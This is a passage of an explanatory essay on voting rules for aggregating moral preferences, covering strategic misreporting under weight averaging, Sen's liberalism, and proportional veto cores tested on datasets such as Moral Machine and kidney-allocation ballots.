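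When the two groups' weights are nearly opposite, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's. The averaged weights are smaller than the majority's but point in nearly the same direction, and only the direction affects which option scores higher.

The minority does even worse if people misreport their preferences. In the example, the majority can pretend to prefer saving older people, reporting weights of 0.90 for numbers and −0.43 for youth. The average weight on youth is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about 0, and the majority wins every dispute. Neither side can gain by changing its report alone, so the two reports form a Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute.

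An equilibrium exists only if the angle is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. At larger angles, at least one group could always gain by changing its report, so the model predicts no stable result.

The finding about honest voters is more worrying for a large public survey, since it doesn't depend on anyone misreporting their preferences. To misreport effectively, people need to know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average, though Feffer and colleagues argue informally that they don't need to coordinate beyond that. More than a million strangers judging crashes online are unlikely to know these things, but a few organised interest groups on a panel might. The model also counts every dispute equally, so it doesn't measure whether the minority wins the cases that matter most to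 that minority.

"Tyranny" is relative here, because other rules can be harsher on the minority. The 30% lose every dispute if the groups vote on each case separately or, as Feffer and colleagues point out, if the system takes the median of each weight. They also lose every dispute under the logarithmic rule, because when more than half the voters submit the same consistent ballot, that ballot is the median on every pair and the rule returns it unchanged. If 60 voters say that a gallon is as bad as 1 bag and 40 say 10, the logarithmic rule gives 1, while the geometric-mean rule gives about 2.5. The median's resistance to extreme answers thus also prevents a sincere minority from affecting the result.

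Copying a randomly chosen voter would let the minority win 30% of disputes on average, but critics have long objected that this leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting rule will be enough by itself, and want people to discuss their differences as well.

### Decisions that belong to one person

Another protection is to take some decisions out of the vote. Baum and Slavkovik describe a person who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her own phone to block nude pictures. Other people's views on nudity are no reason to override her choice. In public systems, a doctor or a representative of an affected group might have similar power over certain decisions.

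The economist Amartya Sen called this condition liberalism, and proved in 1970 that it can conflict with unanimous preferences. In a version of his example, a prude and his neighbour have one copy of a shocking novel. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour most wants the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides for himself whether to read it, the neighbour will and the prude won't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

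Personal exemptions also can't resolve a disagreement over a gasoline tax, because the same rate applies to everyone. A minority that objects to the rate needs some power over the shared decision.

### Which options could society consent to?

Markus Brill, who helped propose the gasoline question in 2015, has since worked on such a power with Chris Dong and others. Their paper *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026) asks which options a society should consent to and leaves the choice among them for later. Each voter ranks the options and says which she approves of. The result can include all, some or none of the options.

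The paper gives three reasons for blocking an option:

- *Too little support.* Too few voters approve of it.
- *Harm to a minority.* It comes at the disproportionate expense of a group with shared objections.
- *A decisively better option.* For example, everyone approves of some other option.

For the second reason, Dong, Brill and their co-authors adapt an idea that Moulin introduced in 1981, that a group's veto should be proportional to its size. Let n be the number of voters. A group of s voters can block an option if

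1. every member disapproves of it, and
2. the share of all the options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n.

The options that no group can block make up the *disapproval veto core*.

Suppose three of ten voters disapprove of all ten options and rank them identically. Since 1 − 3/10 is 0.7, these three can block an option if they prefer more than seven of the ten to it. They can block the option they like least, because they prefer nine others to it, and the next one up, because they prefer eight to it. They can't block the third from the bottom, because they prefer exactly seven to it.

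The researchers also describe the rule as a game with budgets. With ten voters and ten options, each voter has slightly less than the price of blocking one option. Three voters together can afford to block two options, and all ten together can afford to block nine, so at least one option always remains. Moulin showed that if groups had more veto power than their share of the electorate, they could together exclude every option.

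A group can block an option only if its members all prefer enough of the same options to it. If two of the three rank an option last but the third ranks it fifth, there are at most four options that all three prefer to it, which is too few for them to block it together. People also can't veto an option they have said is acceptable, even if they dislike it.

### Giving unpopular options less protection

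The disapproval veto core can include options that nobody approves of. If ten voters all disapprove of every option and rank the options identically, their top choice is still in the core, because none of them prefers another option to it. Doubling every voter's budget would add a requirement of majority approval, but a tenth of the voters could then block up to a fifth of the options.

The *approval-weighted veto core* avoids this by comparing the group's size with the number of people who support the option, instead of with the whole electorate. A group of *s* voters can block an option with *a* supporters when *s*/*a* is greater than the share of options that not every member prefers to it. An option with no supporters is always excluded.

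Suppose the other seven voters approve of everything. The three then have a strength of 3/7, or about 43%, so they can block an option if they prefer more than 57% of the options to it. They prefer at least six of the ten options to each of the four they like least, so they can block four options instead of two. Small groups gain much less. The strength of one voter in ten rises only from 10% to about 11%. Any group larger than an option's set of supporters can block it, so every option that survives has the approval of at least half the voters.

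The researchers deal with decisively better options by adding a filter based on head-to-head majorities, in which approval counts before rank. If at least one option has unanimous approval, only unanimously approved options pass the filter.

### Five sets of ballots

The researchers tried these rules on annotators' rankings of AI replies to ethical questions, ballots from surveys around political elections, weights from the kidney study by Keswani's group, countries' weights from the Moral Machine, and invented electorates. The table covers the first four datasets, which are based on real people's answers. It compares the disapproval veto core on its own with a rule that accepts every option that a majority approves.

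| | Votes tested | Majority approval accepts an option that a minority could block | Veto core accepts an option with under half the voters' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the invented electorates, majority approval failed to protect a minority in 115 of 600 votes. The approval-weighted rule never failed on either count, as its proofs guarantee. It accepted about as many options as majority approval did, so protecting minorities excluded few extra options in these data.

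Without the filter, the approval-weighted rule missed decisively better options. At least one option had everyone's approval in 175 of the votes on AI replies and in all 60 Moral Machine votes, but the rule also accepted other options in most of those 175 votes and in all 60 Moral Machine votes. Adding the filter fixed this, but on the kidney data it usually left only about one option.

These tests are good evidence that majority approval and minority protection can conflict on plausible ballots. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real decision, because the researchers had to invent much of the approval data. They counted a kidney voter as approving of a patient if the voter's fitted weights gave that patient a positive score, and in half the Moral Machine votes they had each country approve of a fixed share of randomly generated policies. The political voters said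 whom they approved of, but many ranked only their favourites, which makes it hard to tell which candidates a minority dislikes most.

In the kidney test, the options were patients, who had no vote. A minority of voters could block a patient they disliked. The rule protects people who hold minority opinions, who are not always the people with the most to lose. A hostile group could veto policies that help a vulnerable one.

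### What a veto costs

A veto leaves the majority worse off when the minority most dislikes the majority's favourite options. Suppose the majority of seven ranks the ten options in the opposite order to the minority of three, and everyone gets 10 points of utility from their favourite, 9 from the next and so on down to 1. Without a veto, the majority chooses its favourite. Compared with that outcome, blocking two options leaves the majority with its third choice, so it loses 14 points in total and the minority gains 6. Under the approval-weighted rule, the majority gets its fifth choice, so it loses 28 points and the minority gains 12.

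If each point mattered five times as much to the three, both vetoes would raise total welfare. The veto is the same size in either case because it depends on rankings and approvals, not on how much people stand to lose. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare would take those losses into account, but it requires comparable utilities, which are hard to get.

A veto can also eliminate every option. The approval-weighted rule returns no options if none has the approval of half the voters, but a car in a crash must still act. The researchers also assume that voters are honest, but a voter who finds an option acceptable can claim to disapprove of it to help eliminate it.

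Whoever writes the list of options can also weaken the veto. If an official adds ten terrible options to the original ten, the three voters can block the five worst of the twenty under the disapproval veto core. All five are added options, so the two original options the voters most wanted to stop are no longer blocked.

### The rate still has to be chosen

For gasoline and trash, the options are the possible values of x. The researchers' definition covers a continuous range if "share of the options" means share of the range's length. Suppose x can be anything from 1 to 100 bags. Seven voters want 1 but approve of every value, while three want 100 and disapprove of anything below 50. Under the disapproval veto core, the three can block the bottom 30% of the range, everything below about 31 bags. If the question instead asks how many gallons are as bad as a bag, the same three can block only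 the values equivalent to less than about 1.4 bags.

A logarithmic scale removes this dependence on the direction of the question, as it did for distance-based rules, and puts the limit at about 4 bags. But the limit still depends on where the range ends. If the range went up to 1,000 bags and the three voters wanted 1,000, they could block everything below about 8.

Even with the scale and range fixed, society has only consented to values from 4 to 100. At 50 cents a bag, the matching gasoline tax could be anything from $2 to $50 a gallon. The median ballot cannot settle the choice because it is still 1, which the minority has blocked. The seven would now choose 4 and the three would choose 100, so they still need a rule for combining their answers.
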